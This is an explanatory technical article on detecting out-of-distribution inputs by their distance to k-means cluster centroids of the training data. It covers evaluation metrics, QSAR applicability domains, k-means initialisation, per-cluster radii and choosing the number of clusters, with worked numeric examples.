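# Detecting out-of-distribution inputs by their distance to clusters of the training data

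## What does it mean for training data to cover an input?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of deciding whether an input to a trained machine-learning model resembles the model's training data. Developers use it to send familiar inputs to the model and unfamiliar ones to a person or a more cautious fallback system. One of the simplest methods uses an algorithm such as k-means to sort the training data into clusters, then flags any input that is too far from the centre of every cluster. This method relies on the idea that a set of training data "covers" some inputs and not others.

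### Why a model needs a gate

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers until its outputs match a set of examples, but it doesn't fix the outputs for other inputs. The model still returns an answer for any input in the right format. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a food classifier, which will label a user's selfie as some kind of food unless something prevents it. Conventional software may show an error message when an input has the wrong type, but machine-learning systems "tend to fail silently", according to *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018).

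A classifier's confidence does not reliably drop for strange inputs, so checking it can't replace a separate gate. A classifier usually gives each class a score, then uses a formula called softmax to turn the scores into positive numbers that add up to one. People read the largest of these numbers as confidence.

A network's confidence doesn't reliably drop on inputs unlike its training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) reports results for a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. The network's average confidence was still 80% on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of its classes, compared with 95% on CIFAR-10 test images.

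They also proved that part of the trouble is built into networks made from ReLUs, a very common component that passes positive numbers on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Such a network cuts the space of inputs into finitely many regions, and inside each region every class score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Now take an input and multiply it by a growing factor. Because the regions are convex and finite in number, the input eventually enters one region and never leaves it. From there on, the gap between the top score and the others grows in proportion to the factor, and softmax depends exponentially on those gaps. With two classes, a gap of 0.5 gives a confidence of 62%, and a gap of 5 gives 99.3%. Confidence therefore approaches 100% in almost every direction, provided that no two classes have the same linear part in the region. (The theorem needs inputs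 that can grow without limit. Pixel values can't, so it does not by itself explain the house numbers.)

The same paper also proves a more encouraging theorem about a different kind of classifier, whose scores are sums of terms that shrink with distance from the training examples. Far enough from all the examples, its confidence falls to roughly one divided by the number of classes. So a classifier can lose confidence away from its data if its calculation includes distance to the data.

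### Turning inputs into points

Distance requires inputs to be points in a space. For some data this is easy. A pump with two sensors produces a temperature and a vibration reading, and the pair is a feature vector, an ordered list of numbers that describes one input. The usual distance between two such lists is the Euclidean one, the straight-line distance of school geometry extended to any number of coordinates:

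d(x, y) = √((x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)² + … + (xₙ − yₙ)²)

Readings of (60, 2) and (63, 6) are √(9 + 16) = 5 apart. The meaning of this distance is unclear because it combines degrees with millimetres per second, and the choice of units affects every distance check.

Measuring distances between photographs or between sentences takes more work. Moving a camera slightly changes nearly every pixel of a photograph but not the scene, so practitioners tend to compare embeddings instead. An embedding is the list of numbers by which a neural network represents an input internally. For example, one of the image classifiers studied in *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) turns each photograph into 768 numbers just before its final layer. Distances between embeddings can reflect differences in content much better than distances between pixels, but only to the extent that the network encodes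 those differences. If the embedding doesn't capture what makes an input unusual, the input will land among the normal ones.

### A new look or a new kind of thing

Statisticians treat training data as random draws from a joint probability distribution over inputs X and correct answers Y. Further draws from that distribution are in-distribution, and draws from any other are out-of-distribution (OOD). OOD is a very wide category, so researchers divide it by what has changed from the training distribution.

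The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) describes covariate shift as a change in P(X), the distribution of inputs, between training and test while P(Y | X), the probability of each answer given the input, stays the same. For example, a vehicle detector trained on clear daytime pictures may be used in fog, where lorries look different but should still be labelled as lorries. In semantic shift, the input contains a new kind of content for which the model has no correct answer, such as a bicycle shown to a classifier without a bicycle class. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two shifts as separate axes, so an input can move along either or both. A picture of a bicycle at night moves along both if the classifier was trained on daytime pictures and has no bicycle class.

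Whether a detector should flag both kinds of shift depends partly on how the model will be used. According to Yang and colleagues, most research on OOD detection aims at semantic shift, because people expect a good classifier to cope with changes in style or lighting. In medical imaging, however, a model's developers may want it to decline any input that departs from the training conditions. Yang and colleagues offer a second definition that covers this case better, in which an input is OOD if the model can't generalise to it or its developers don't want it to. A distance check doesn't take the developers' wishes into account. A photo of a lorry in fog and one of a bicycle in sunlight may be equally far from the training clusters, and the check will then flag both or neither.

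Concept drift is another kind of change, and no measurement of the inputs' position can detect it, because the inputs look the same as before and only the right answers change. This happens, for instance, when a new vehicle closely resembles an existing class but belongs in another.

### One input or a whole batch

All these definitions compare distributions, and estimating a distribution takes many inputs. A natural approach, called drift detection, is to collect a batch of inputs and test whether it looks like the training data as a whole.

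The SafeML monitoring method (Aslansefat, Sorokos and colleagues, *SafeML*, 2020) records during training how each feature's values are distributed within each class, as a curve giving the share of examples at or below each value (the empirical cumulative distribution function). During operation, it collects inputs in a buffer, groups them by the class the model assigns, computes the same curves and measures their distance from the training curves. One of its measures, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, is the largest vertical gap between two curves. The system carries on if the distance is small, but switches to an alternative or calls a human operator if it is large. A self-driving car, for example, might ask the driver to take over.

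The buffer has to be large enough for the comparison to be meaningful. In *Keep your Distance*, Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2022) calculated the buffer size for a classifier of driving styles in CARLA, a driving simulator. A power calculation, which estimates how much data a test needs to detect a given difference, gave 91 samples, and they used 120, or four seconds of driving, to leave a safety margin. The points that one of their classifiers got wrong were, as a group, further from the training data than those it got right, with average Kolmogorov–Smirnov distances of 0.083 and 0.019.

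That association is real, but the test of the alarm was lenient because Farhad and colleagues counted a batch as wrong only when the classifier failed on all 120 samples. Even then, the balance between true and false alarms was much worse for the dangerous driving style than for the moderate one. *Q-SafeML* (2025), which extends the method to quantum machine learning, notes that DIN SPEC 92005, a German specification on uncertainty in machine learning, cites SafeML. It also lists threshold tuning as a remaining challenge.

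A batch test cannot determine whether a single input is out of distribution. Rabanser and colleagues say this of their own tests, which compare whole samples of data. DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, a guide to a toolkit for checking datasets, warns that a batch can pass even if it contains a few serious anomalies, because the normal inputs dilute them. The mix of inputs can also shift when each one may look familiar, for example if a class that made up half the training images becomes rare in use. Many shifts do no harm. A deployed system may well need both drift tests and checks on individual inputs. The clustering check evaluates each input as it arrives, without waiting for a batch to accumulate.

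### Covered, probable and correct

An input is covered if it lies close enough to some of the training data. Write e(x) for the embedding of input x, and r for the largest distance one is willing to call close. In the plainest version, x is covered when

‖e(x) − e(xᵢ)‖ ≤ r for at least one training example xᵢ,

where the double bars denote Euclidean distance. The clustering check replaces the individual examples with cluster centres, which are far fewer.

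Whether the training data covers an input depends on where the input lies relative to that data, while whether the input is in-distribution depends on which distribution it came from. The two usually go together, but not always. Because a training set is finite, a rare input from the same distribution may have no near neighbour in it. An input from a different distribution can also lie close to many training examples. Some papers avoid this difficulty by defining in-distribution and OOD by location. For example, *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines OOD inputs as the part of the input space outside the in-distribution part.

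Coverage also differs from high probability, which depends on how much of the data lies in a region. Under the plain definition, an input is covered if it is close to even one training example. Suppose a training set has 10,000 pictures taken by day and 20 taken at night, and the night pictures are all much alike. The probability of a new picture like those 20 is only about one in 500, but it is covered because it has 20 close neighbours.

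Probability is also difficult to use in practice because it has to be estimated. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, found that advanced models trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs could give higher probability estimates for pictures of house numbers than for CIFAR-10 pictures. A high estimate therefore doesn't prove that the training set contained anything similar.

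A classifier can also get an input wrong when the training data covers it. *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (2023) plots skin images by their position in a classifier's internal space and finds some malignant lesions deep inside the cluster of benign ones. The classifier gets these images wrong even though they are well covered by any distance rule. Shin and Kim treat detecting such errors as a separate problem from OOD detection, and report that distance methods designed for OOD detection do worse at it than plain softmax confidence. Conversely, a classifier may correctly label an image of a lorry in light fog even if the image is some way from the training data.

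The word "coverage" can be confusing because it has established meanings in neighbouring fields that don't refer to distance from training data. Software testers use it for the share of a program's code that their tests execute. In statistics, the coverage of a confidence interval is how often intervals built by the same method contain the true value. Shin and Kim use it for the share of inputs for which a classifier makes a prediction when it is allowed to abstain.

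### The chemists' applicability domain

Yang and colleagues date the term "OOD detection" to 2017, but chemists had met the same problem well before. They build QSAR (quantitative structure–activity relationship) models, which predict a property of a compound, such as its toxicity, from numbers describing its structure. A model fitted to simple alcohols may be worthless for pesticides, and a regulator who relies on its predictions needs to know that. In 2004 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, adopted principles for validating QSAR models for regulatory use. One is that a model should have a defined "domain of applicability", the set of compounds for which its developers vouch for its predictions.

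How to draw the border of that domain was left open by the principle's wording, and chemists tried many ways. A 2005 review by Joanna Jaworska and colleagues sorted them into four families:

- **Ranges.** A compound is inside if each of its descriptors, such as its weight, falls between the smallest and largest values in the training set. The domain is a box.
- **Geometric hulls.** The domain is the smallest convex shape that contains all the training compounds. It fits more tightly than a box.
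- **Distances.** A compound is inside if it lies near enough to the training data, by its distance to their centre or to individual compounds.
- **Densities.** The chemist estimates a probability density from the training set and accepts compounds where it is high enough.

If the training compounds form two separate groups, a box or hull around them also encloses the empty space between the groups. Using a single centre has a similar problem, since the centre may sit in the middle of that space. Giving each group its own centre fixes this, which is the reason for clustering the data before measuring distances.

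### Counting a detector's mistakes

To compare detectors, researchers have each one score a set of in-distribution inputs and a set of OOD inputs. If a higher score means a more unusual input, the detector flags every input that scores above some threshold. Flagging an in-distribution input is a false alarm, and accepting an OOD input is a miss. A lower threshold gives fewer misses but more false alarms.

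The most common summary of a detector's performance is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which doesn't require choosing a threshold. The curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input scores higher than a randomly chosen in-distribution one, so random guessing gives 50% and perfect detection gives 100%. In the house-number experiment, Hein and colleagues got an AUROC of 85% by treating low confidence as a sign that an input was OOD.

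A second popular measure fixes one threshold. Papers call it "FPR95" or "FPR at 95% TPR", the false-positive rate when the true-positive rate is 95%, but they disagree about which class is positive. Hendrycks and colleagues treat the OOD inputs as positive, so their figure is a false-alarm rate, the share of normal inputs flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95% of OOD inputs. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, treat the in-distribution inputs as positive. Their figure is a miss rate, the share of OOD inputs accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of normal inputs, and it is this rate that they report falling from 34.7% to 4.3%. Both conventions have lasted, and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) still follows the second.

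The difference can be large. Suppose 900 of 1,000 OOD inputs score higher than every normal input, and the other 100 score just like normal ones. To flag 950 of the OOD inputs, the detector must flag half of those 100, which means also flagging about half of all normal inputs. Its FPR95 is then about 50% by the first convention. If it instead accepts 95% of normal inputs, it also accepts about 95 of the 1,000 OOD inputs, so its FPR95 is about 9.5% by the second convention. The AUROC is 95% under both conventions, provided that the direction of the score is reversed along with the labels.

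Neither figure reflects how rare OOD inputs are in use. Suppose one input in 1,000 is OOD, and a detector catches 95% of them with a false-alarm rate of 5%. Out of 100,000 inputs, it will correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 4,995, so fewer than 2% of its flags will be correct.

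## How does the clustering check work?

Developers do most of the work for the clustering check before the model goes into use, by grouping the training data and saving a short summary of each group. At run time, the check only has to compare each input with these summaries.

Balditsyn, Lalanda and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Machine Learning-Based Pervasive Systems*, divide the work this way in a system that recognises what smartphone users are doing from their phones' motion sensors. They calculate the centres and a distance threshold from existing recordings. Once the system is running, it gives each prediction a green flag if the input seems familiar and a red one if it doesn't. (Their system also uses two other measures of uncertainty.)

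In outline, developers take these steps before deployment:

1. Put the features on a common scale and save the scaling constants.
2. Run k-means to divide the training points into k clusters.
3. Save each cluster's centroid, which is the mean of its points.
4. Set a radius for each cluster, or a single distance threshold for all of them.

The check then does the following with each new input:

1. Turn the input into a point, using the same embedding and scaling constants as before.
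2. Calculate the point's distance from every centroid.
3. If the clusters have their own radii, divide each distance by the radius of that cluster.
4. Take the smallest result. Accept the input if it is no greater than the threshold, and flag it otherwise.

If the developers retrain the network that produces the embeddings, they have to repeat the offline steps, because the old centroids were computed from the old network's embeddings.

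A training set of ten points is enough to show all of this by hand. Each point has two features, and the points form two groups:

- **Group A:** (0,0), (2,0), (0,2), (2,2) and (1,1)
- **Group B:** (8,8), (14,8), (8,14), (14,14) and (11,11)

Each group consists of the corners of a square and its middle. The square in group B is three times as wide.

### Scaling the features

The ten points need no scaling if both features have the same unit, but features with unrelated units, such as the pump's temperature and vibration, need to be scaled.

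A common remedy is to divide each feature by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely its values spread. Stanforth (2008) argues against this in *Extending K-Means Clustering for Analysis of Quantitative Structure Activity Relationships (QSAR)*, a doctoral thesis that develops the clustering check for chemical models. Suppose two features both run from −1 to 1. One takes only the two extreme values, half the time each, while the other spreads evenly over the range. The two-valued feature separates the data into groups, but it also has the larger standard deviation (1 against 0.58), so the division shrinks this useful feature relative to the other one.

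Stanforth instead stretches and shifts each feature so that its 5th percentile lands on −1 and its 95th percentile on +1:

x′ = 2(x − p₅) / (p₉₅ − p₅) − 1

The scale doesn't depend on the most extreme tenth of the values, so a faulty reading can't distort it. If the percentiles are 40 and 80 degrees for the pump's temperature, and 1 and 9 millimetres per second for its vibration, then after scaling the readings (60, 2) and (63, 6) are 0.15 apart in temperature and 1 apart in vibration.

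### Finding the centroids

The k-means algorithm looks for k centroids that make the within-cluster sum of squares as small as possible. Write x₁ to xₙ for the training points and c₁ to cₖ for the centroids. The quantity to minimise is

W = Σᵢ minⱼ ‖xᵢ − cⱼ‖²

W is the sum of the squared distances from each training point to its nearest centroid. For the ten points with centroids at (1,1) and (11,11), the four corners of group A contribute 2 each and the four corners of group B contribute 18 each. The two middle points contribute nothing, so W = 8 + 72 = 80.

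Finding the best possible centroids is an NP-hard problem, which means that nobody knows a fast method that works in every case. Practitioners use a simple procedure, often called Lloyd's algorithm, that improves a rough guess:

1. **Initialise.** Choose k starting centroids, for example k of the training points.
2. **Assign.** Put every training point in the cluster of its nearest centroid.
3. **Update.** Move each centroid to the mean of the points in its cluster.
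4. **Repeat** the assign and update steps until no point changes cluster.

Suppose the algorithm starts on the ten points with a poor guess that puts both centroids in group A, at (1,1) and (2,2). The point (2,2) and all of group B are nearer to the centroid at (2,2), so they form one cluster, and the other four points of group A form the other. The update moves the centroids to (0.75, 0.75) and (9.5, 9.5). Now (2,2) is nearer to (0.75, 0.75), so it joins the rest of group A, and the next update moves the centroids to (1,1) and (11,11). A third assignment changes nothing, so the algorithm stops. W is 888 after the first assignment, 103 after the second and 80 after the third.

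W can't rise at either step. Assigning a point to its nearest centroid can only reduce that point's contribution. Moving a centroid to the mean helps because of an identity that Arthur and Vassilvitskii (2006), in *k-means++*, use in their proofs. For a set of m points with mean c, and any other location z,

Σ‖x − z‖² = Σ‖x − c‖² + m‖c − z‖²

Placing the centroid anywhere other than the mean therefore increases the sum of squares. For instance, moving group A's centroid from (1,1) to (2,1) would raise the group's sum of squares from 8 to 13. Since W falls whenever a point moves to a strictly nearer centroid, the algorithm never returns to an earlier grouping. The number of groupings is finite (at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 for ten points and two clusters), so the algorithm must stop.

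On a large dataset, developers can stop the algorithm before every point has settled in a cluster. In scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, it runs for at most 300 rounds by default, according to the *KMeans* reference page. The library's *Clustering* user guide adds that it stops sooner if the centroids have almost stopped moving. Each round takes about n × k × d multiplications, where d is the number of features. For very large datasets, the guide describes a "mini-batch" variant that updates the centroids from small random samples, usually with only slightly worse results.

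### When a bad start leaves centroids in empty space

The algorithm stops at a local optimum, a grouping that neither step can improve, though a much better one may exist. It recovered from a poor start in the ten-point example, but with as few as four points it can fail in a way that matters for the coverage check.

Suppose four points lie at the corners of a long rectangle: (0,0), (0,1), (10,0) and (10,1). The sensible clusters are the left pair and the right pair, which give W = 1. If the centroids start at the two left corners, (10,0) joins the bottom cluster because it is slightly nearer to (0,0) than to (0,1), and (10,1) joins the top one for the same reason. The centroids then move to the cluster means, (5,0) and (5,1). No point is nearer to the other centroid, so the algorithm stops with W = 100. The ratio between the two values of W grows without limit as the rectangle gets longer.

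Both centroids are now in the middle of the gap, five units from the nearest training point. A coverage check built on them would give a perfect score to an input at (5,0), which resembles nothing in the training data. If the algorithm picks two of the four corners at random as its starting centroids, it has a one in three chance of producing these centroids.

Arthur and Vassilvitskii's k-means++ makes this kind of start unlikely. It picks one training point at random as the first centroid, then picks each further centroid from the training points with probability proportional to D(x)², where D(x) is the distance from point x to the nearest centroid chosen so far. After a first pick of (0,0), the other three corners have weights of 1, 100 and 101, so the chance of picking the other left corner next is 1 in 202. Once it has k starting centroids, the algorithm continues as before.

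Arthur and Vassilvitskii prove that the average value of W with this method is at most 8(ln k + 2) times the lowest possible value. This limit is loose, at about 34 times the optimum for ten clusters, but ordinary random starts have no such limit. The method did far better than the guarantee in their experiments. On an artificial dataset of 10,000 points in ten tight, widely separated clusters, random starts gave an average score of 10,898 over 20 runs with k = 10, and k-means++ gave 5.1. On a real dataset of 494,019 network-intrusion records, the score from random starts was 15 to 660 times the score from k-means++, depending on k.

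Another remedy is to run k-means several times from different starts and keep the result with the lowest W. This helps, but it doesn't replace choosing starts well. In the same experiments, the best of the 20 random starts on the artificial dataset still scored 2,527. Random starts tend to put two centroids in one cluster and leave two other clusters to share one, and the algorithm then can't separate the merged clusters. Merging clusters is the more harmful kind of mistake for a coverage check because the merged cluster's ball will contain the space between the two groups. The library starts with k-means++ by default, and developers can add restarts.

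Stanforth avoids randomness altogether with a method called intelligent k-means, which builds starting clusters from the outside of the data inwards:

1. Find the mean of the whole dataset and the remaining point furthest from it.
2. Form a cluster around that point by running k-means with two centroids, one of which stays fixed at the overall mean.
3. Remove the new cluster and repeat until no points remain.
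4. Dissolve clusters that are too small, then run ordinary k-means from the ones that are left.

The overall mean of the ten points is (6,6), and the point furthest from it is (14,14). The cluster around (14,14) contains every point of group B except (8,8), which is nearer to the overall mean. The next cluster forms around (0,0) and contains all of group A. That leaves (8,8) as a cluster of one. If the developer dissolves clusters with a single member, the final run of k-means adds (8,8) to group B, and the centroids settle at (1,1) and (11,11). The same data always give the same clusters, which helps a regulator or colleague reproduce the check. Stanforth presents the result as a sensible grouping, not as the best possible one.

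### Tiles instead of natural groups

Stanforth uses clusters to cover the region that the training data occupy, and the borders between neighbouring clusters have no meaning of their own. People usually run k-means for a different purpose, which is to discover kinds of things, such as types of customer. They then need the clusters to reflect real groups, and have reason to worry if a different starting point produces different ones.

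The check can work even when the training data has no natural groups. If the training points form one long continuous band, for example, k-means will cut the band at fairly arbitrary places, and two runs may cut it differently. Both sets of clusters will still cover the band. It helps that the clusters touch, since gaps between them would cause false alarms. The check also works on a curved band or a ring, given enough clusters.

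Stanforth concludes that local optima do less harm here than in ordinary clustering, since different groupings "cover much the same region of feature space". This is convincing when the data form a continuous mass, but less so when they form separate clumps, because one grouping can cover a large gap that another leaves out, as in the long rectangle example. It is therefore still worthwhile to choose the starting points carefully.

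The clusters also don't need to match the classes that a model predicts. K-means doesn't use the labels, so one class may be split across several clusters, and one cluster may contain several classes. The number of clusters does matter, and choosing it is a separate problem.

### Giving each cluster an edge

Centroids alone don't show where the training data end, because every possible input has a nearest centroid. The points nearer to one centroid than to any other form that centroid's Voronoi cell, and the cells fill the entire space. In the example, the line x + y = 12 divides the plane into two cells. An input at (1000, 1000) falls in group B's cell, although it is about 1,400 units from any training point.

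With more clusters, some cells in the middle may be closed, but the outer ones always extend to infinity. So being in a cell doesn't show that the training data covers an input, and each cluster needs a boundary.

Stanforth draws the edge as a sphere around the centroid (a circle in two dimensions, and a hypersphere in more than three). K-means uses Euclidean distance, which treats all directions alike, so its clusters tend to be roughly round. He reports that a sphere was generally a fair approximation in practice, but it fits elongated clusters poorly because it contains a lot of empty space on either side of them. K-means also responds poorly to elongated clusters, according to the scikit-learn guide.

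His summary of cluster j has three parts: its number of points Nⱼ, its centroid cⱼ and its squared radius Rⱼ. To find Rⱼ, he takes the squared distance of every member from the centroid and uses the 95th percentile. At least 95% of the members are then inside the sphere or on its surface. Using the most distant member would include them all, but a single stray point could then inflate the sphere enormously. With the percentile, it makes no difference whether the stray point is just outside or a thousand units away. (Other percentiles are possible, and the choice affects how many false alarms the check raises.)

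The score for an input x is

D(x) = minⱼ ‖x − cⱼ‖² / Rⱼ

D is below 1 inside a sphere, 1 on the boundary of the covered region and above 1 outside it. Because both the distance and the radius are squared, an input two radii from a centroid has a ratio of 4. The square root of the ratio is the normalised distance, which is the distance from the centroid divided by the cluster's radius. The normalised distance is easier to read and leads to the same decisions, since both measures equal 1 at the boundary.

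In the example, the squared distances in group A are 0, 2, 2, 2 and 2. Their 95th percentile is 2, so group A's radius is √2 ≈ 1.41. Group B's squared radius is 18, so its radius is √18 ≈ 4.24.

The cluster sizes Nⱼ don't appear in the score, so the check measures coverage, not probability. But a cluster with only one member has a radius of zero, which makes the formula divide by zero. Developers can drop such a cluster, merge it with a neighbour or set a minimum radius.

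### One threshold for all clusters or a radius for each

A simpler version of the check has no radii and compares the distance to the nearest centroid with one global threshold. Balditsyn and colleagues set this threshold at the 99th percentile of the distances in a validation set, a separate set of recordings.

A global threshold has to be large enough for the most spread-out clusters, so it can be far too large for the compact ones. In the example, four of the ten training points are 4.24 from their centroid, so any high percentile gives a threshold of 4.24. That fits group B exactly, but around group A it gives a circle with nine times the area of the one that fits.

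The table gives the distances for four new inputs. The global threshold accepts an input if either plain distance is at most 4.24, and the check with separate radii accepts it if either normalised distance is at most 1.

| Input | Distance to A | Distance to B | Normalised, A | Normalised, B | Global threshold | Separate radii |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1) | 3.00 | 12.21 | 2.12 | 2.88 | accept | flag |
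| (14.5, 11) | 16.80 | 3.50 | 11.88 | 0.82 | accept | accept |
| (6, 6) | 7.07 | 7.07 | 5.00 | 1.67 | flag | flag |
| (5, 5) | 5.66 | 8.49 | 4.00 | 2.00 | flag | flag |

The input (4,1) is more than twice as far from the centre of group A as any member of that group. The global threshold misses this because it permits distances that are normal only in group B.

The input (14.5, 11) passes both tests, although it is 3.04 units from the nearest training point and (4, 1) is only 2.24 units from its nearest. A check that used a single limit on the distance to the nearest training example could therefore accept (4, 1) and flag (14.5, 11). Using a separate radius for each cluster assumes that the same departure means less where the training data are widely scattered, which is often reasonable. If a pump's temperature normally varies by ten degrees at full load and by one degree when idling, a difference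 of three degrees is unusual only when the pump is idling. But wide scatter can also be a sign that the developers have too few examples in that part of the space, and then a large radius makes the check too lenient.

K-means tends to produce clusters of different sizes, which strengthens the case for separate radii. Stanforth observed smaller cells in the dense interior of a dataset and larger ones elsewhere. But a cluster's own radius may be estimated from only a handful of points, while a global threshold uses all the data. With five points, as in the example, the 95th percentile is in effect the largest distance.

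The input (14.5, 11) also shows a limitation of assuming that clusters are spherical. A simple range check would have flagged this input, because its first feature is larger than that of any training point. The clustering check accepts it because the circle around group B has to reach the corners of the square, and so extends beyond its sides.

When each cluster has its own radius, the program has to divide the distance to each centroid by that cluster's radius before picking the smallest result. An easy mistake is to find the nearest centroid first and then divide only that distance. The input (5,5) is nearer to the centroid of group A, but its smallest normalised distance is to group B. This input fails either way, but the order can change the decision for others. Suppose one cluster is centred at 0 on a line and has a radius of 10, and another is centred at 12 and has a radius of 1. An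 input at 8 is nearer to the small cluster's centroid but is four radii away from it. Its normalised distance to the large cluster is only 0.8, so the check should accept it.

### What happens with a single cluster

With only one cluster, the centroid of the ten points is at (6,6), in the empty space between the groups. An input at (6,6) therefore has a distance of zero, the best possible score, although the two-cluster check flags it, as the table shows.

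The single cluster must have a large radius to cover the data on either side. The 95th percentile of the squared distances is about 103 if calculated by interpolating between neighbouring values, as most statistical software does. This gives a radius of 10.1. The training point (14,14) is outside the cluster because it is 11.3 from the mean. This check accepts an input unlike any of the training data and flags one of the training examples.

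A smaller threshold won't fix this, because it would reject the training data first, while the inputs at the centre would still have the best scores. The only solution is to use more centroids. The same problem can occur on a smaller scale inside any cluster that spans a gap, and a person is unlikely to notice it in an embedding with hundreds of dimensions.

### Smoothing the boundary

The plain score depends only on the cluster closest to the input, so the boundary of the covered region has a kink wherever the closest cluster changes. Stanforth's plot of eight clusters of chemical compounds, by molecular weight and affinity for water, shows these kinks. They are artifacts of where k-means divided the data, and another run might put them elsewhere.

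To remove them, he lets every cluster contribute to the score, with the closer ones counting for more. Write dⱼ = ‖x − cⱼ‖² / Rⱼ for the input's squared normalised distance to cluster j. Give cluster j a weight proportional to 1/dⱼ, and scale the weights so that they add up to 1. This scheme comes from fuzzy clustering, in which a point can belong partly to several clusters. The weighted average of the distances is then

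k / (1/d₁ + 1/d₂ + … + 1/dₖ)

which is the harmonic mean of the distances. For the input (4,1), d is 4.5 for group A and 8.28 for group B. The weights are 0.65 and 0.35, and the average is 5.8.

This average is too high to use as it stands, because distant clusters pull it up even for an input that is well covered by one of them. The training point (14,14) is exactly on the boundary of group B, but its harmonic mean is almost 2. Stanforth corrects this by replacing k with a constant s:

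D_smooth(x) = s / (1/d₁ + 1/d₂ + … + 1/dₖ)

He calculates the sum in the denominator for every training point and sets s to the 5th percentile of those sums, so about 95% of the training points score 1 or less. In the example, s is about 1.007, which lowers the score of (14, 14) to almost exactly 1. The input (4, 1) scores 2.9, so the check still flags it, and (14.5, 11) scores 0.68, about the same as with the plain formula.

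The smoothed boundary is less closely tied to the individual clusters, so Stanforth expected it to change less when k-means divides the data differently, and he later tested this on chemical data. A drawback is that smoothing can fill narrow gaps between clusters. Suppose an input is midway between two clusters and has d = 1.21 for both. The plain score is 1.21, and the check flags the input. In the smoothed formula the denominator is 1.65, so the input passes unless s exceeds 1.65. This prevents a false alarm if the gap exists only because the training set is small, but causes a miss if normal inputs never fall there.

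The plain formula is a good starting point because it is easier to explain, a person can trace its result to one cluster, and it doesn't need the extra constant. Developers can try the smoothed version if small changes in the clustering alter too many decisions.

### What the check stores and what it costs to run

The plain check must store k centroids of d numbers each and k radii, for a total of k(d + 1) numbers. For the ten-point example, that is six numbers, compared with 20 for the training data. The check must also store any scaling constants.

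The check saves more space as the dataset grows, because its size depends on the number of clusters and not on the number of training examples. Suppose that 100 clusters cover a million training images, each with an embedding of 768 numbers. The check stores 76,900 numbers, or about 300 kilobytes at four bytes per number, while the embeddings themselves would fill about three gigabytes. With ten million images, the check would need no more space if 100 clusters were still enough.

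Checking an input takes about k × d operations, each of which subtracts two coordinates, squares the difference and adds it to a running total. That is 4 operations in the ten-point example and 76,800 for the images. The neural network that produces the embedding usually does far more arithmetic, so the check adds very little delay if the model calculates the embedding anyway. Comparing squared distances with squared radii avoids taking square roots. If the system needs only a decision and not a score, it can stop at the first cluster it finds that contains the input.

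Another reason Stanforth gives for keeping summaries instead of examples is that a method that compares each input with individual training points needs the whole training set, so anyone who publishes the model must publish the data too. He also argues that keeping every point preserves noise, since a few odd points can change the boundary around them. Averaging points into centroids removes some of that noise, but also real detail finer than the clusters, such as a small hole in the middle of one.

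## How many clusters should there be?

Developers have to choose k, the number of clusters, before they run k-means, and the algorithm will then produce that many clusters even if the data contain no groups. Minimizing the within-cluster sum of squares, W, isn't enough to choose k, because the best grouping into k + 1 clusters always has a W at least as low as that of the best grouping into k, and W reaches zero when every training point has its own cluster.

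### Looking for the elbow

A popular rule of thumb, the elbow method, is to run k-means with k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, plot W against k, and choose the k at which the curve bends and flattens. The reasoning is that while k is smaller than the number of real groups, an extra cluster separates two groups and W falls sharply. Once k reaches that number, an extra cluster can only split a real group, which reduces W much less.

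The table shows the lowest possible W for the ten-point example. (The last column is for comparison with data that have no groups, which come up below.)

| k | Lowest W | Fall from previous k | 580/k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 580 | | 580 |
| 2 | 80 | 500 | 290 |
| 3 | 50 | 30 | 193 |
| 4 | 32 | 18 | 145 |
| 5 | 17 | 15 | 116 |
| 6 | 8 | 9 | 97 |

The second cluster lowers W by 500 and the third by only 30, so the elbow is at k = 2. On larger datasets, k-means may stop at a poor grouping for one value of k, which can put a false kink in the curve. Running it from several starting points for each k makes this less likely.

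The idea goes back to the psychologist Robert Thorndike's humorous presidential address to the Psychometric Society, *Who Belongs in the Family?* (1953). Thorndike wanted to sort 12 Air Force jobs into families, using ratings of each job on 19 attributes. He admitted that he was "stumped" by the number of families, but suggested that a sudden flattening of the curve might reveal it. His curve showed the average distance within clusters, not the sum of squares. He then tested the suggestion on three artificial datasets, each built around four centres, and concluded that the curves gave it little support.

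The method spread anyway. Tibshirani and Walther (2005) call it "statistical folklore", and researchers still use it. For example, *Investigation of regional variations in CO₂ growth rates* (2026) uses it with another method to choose the number of clusters for each year of its data, and gets four in most years and five in 2020 and 2021.

### Curves that bend without any groups

A bend in the curve doesn't show that the data contain groups. Suppose the training points fill a square evenly. Four clusters can divide it into four smaller squares with sides half as long, which cuts the squared distances to a quarter. In d dimensions, k equal cubes have sides proportional to k^(−1/d), so

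W is roughly proportional to k^(−2/d)

In two dimensions, W falls from 1 to 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. The second cluster removes half of the original W, the third removes a sixth and the fourth a twelfth. Someone looking for an elbow in this curve could easily find one at 2, 3 or 4 clusters. The last column of the table gives the same curve starting from 580.

The curve flattens as the number of dimensions grows. In 384 dimensions, a common size for sentence embeddings, the formula gives a drop in W of only about 2% between k = 1 and k = 100. The formula assumes many points per cluster, but *The elbow statistic* (Pérez-Reche, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a fixed number of points, n. As the number of dimensions grows, W for structureless data becomes proportional to n − k, a straight line with no elbow. Real embeddings usually vary mostly along far fewer directions, so their curves fall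 faster. Well-separated groups can still produce a clear elbow in high dimensions. The lack of an elbow therefore suggests that there are no such groups, but it doesn't help in choosing k.

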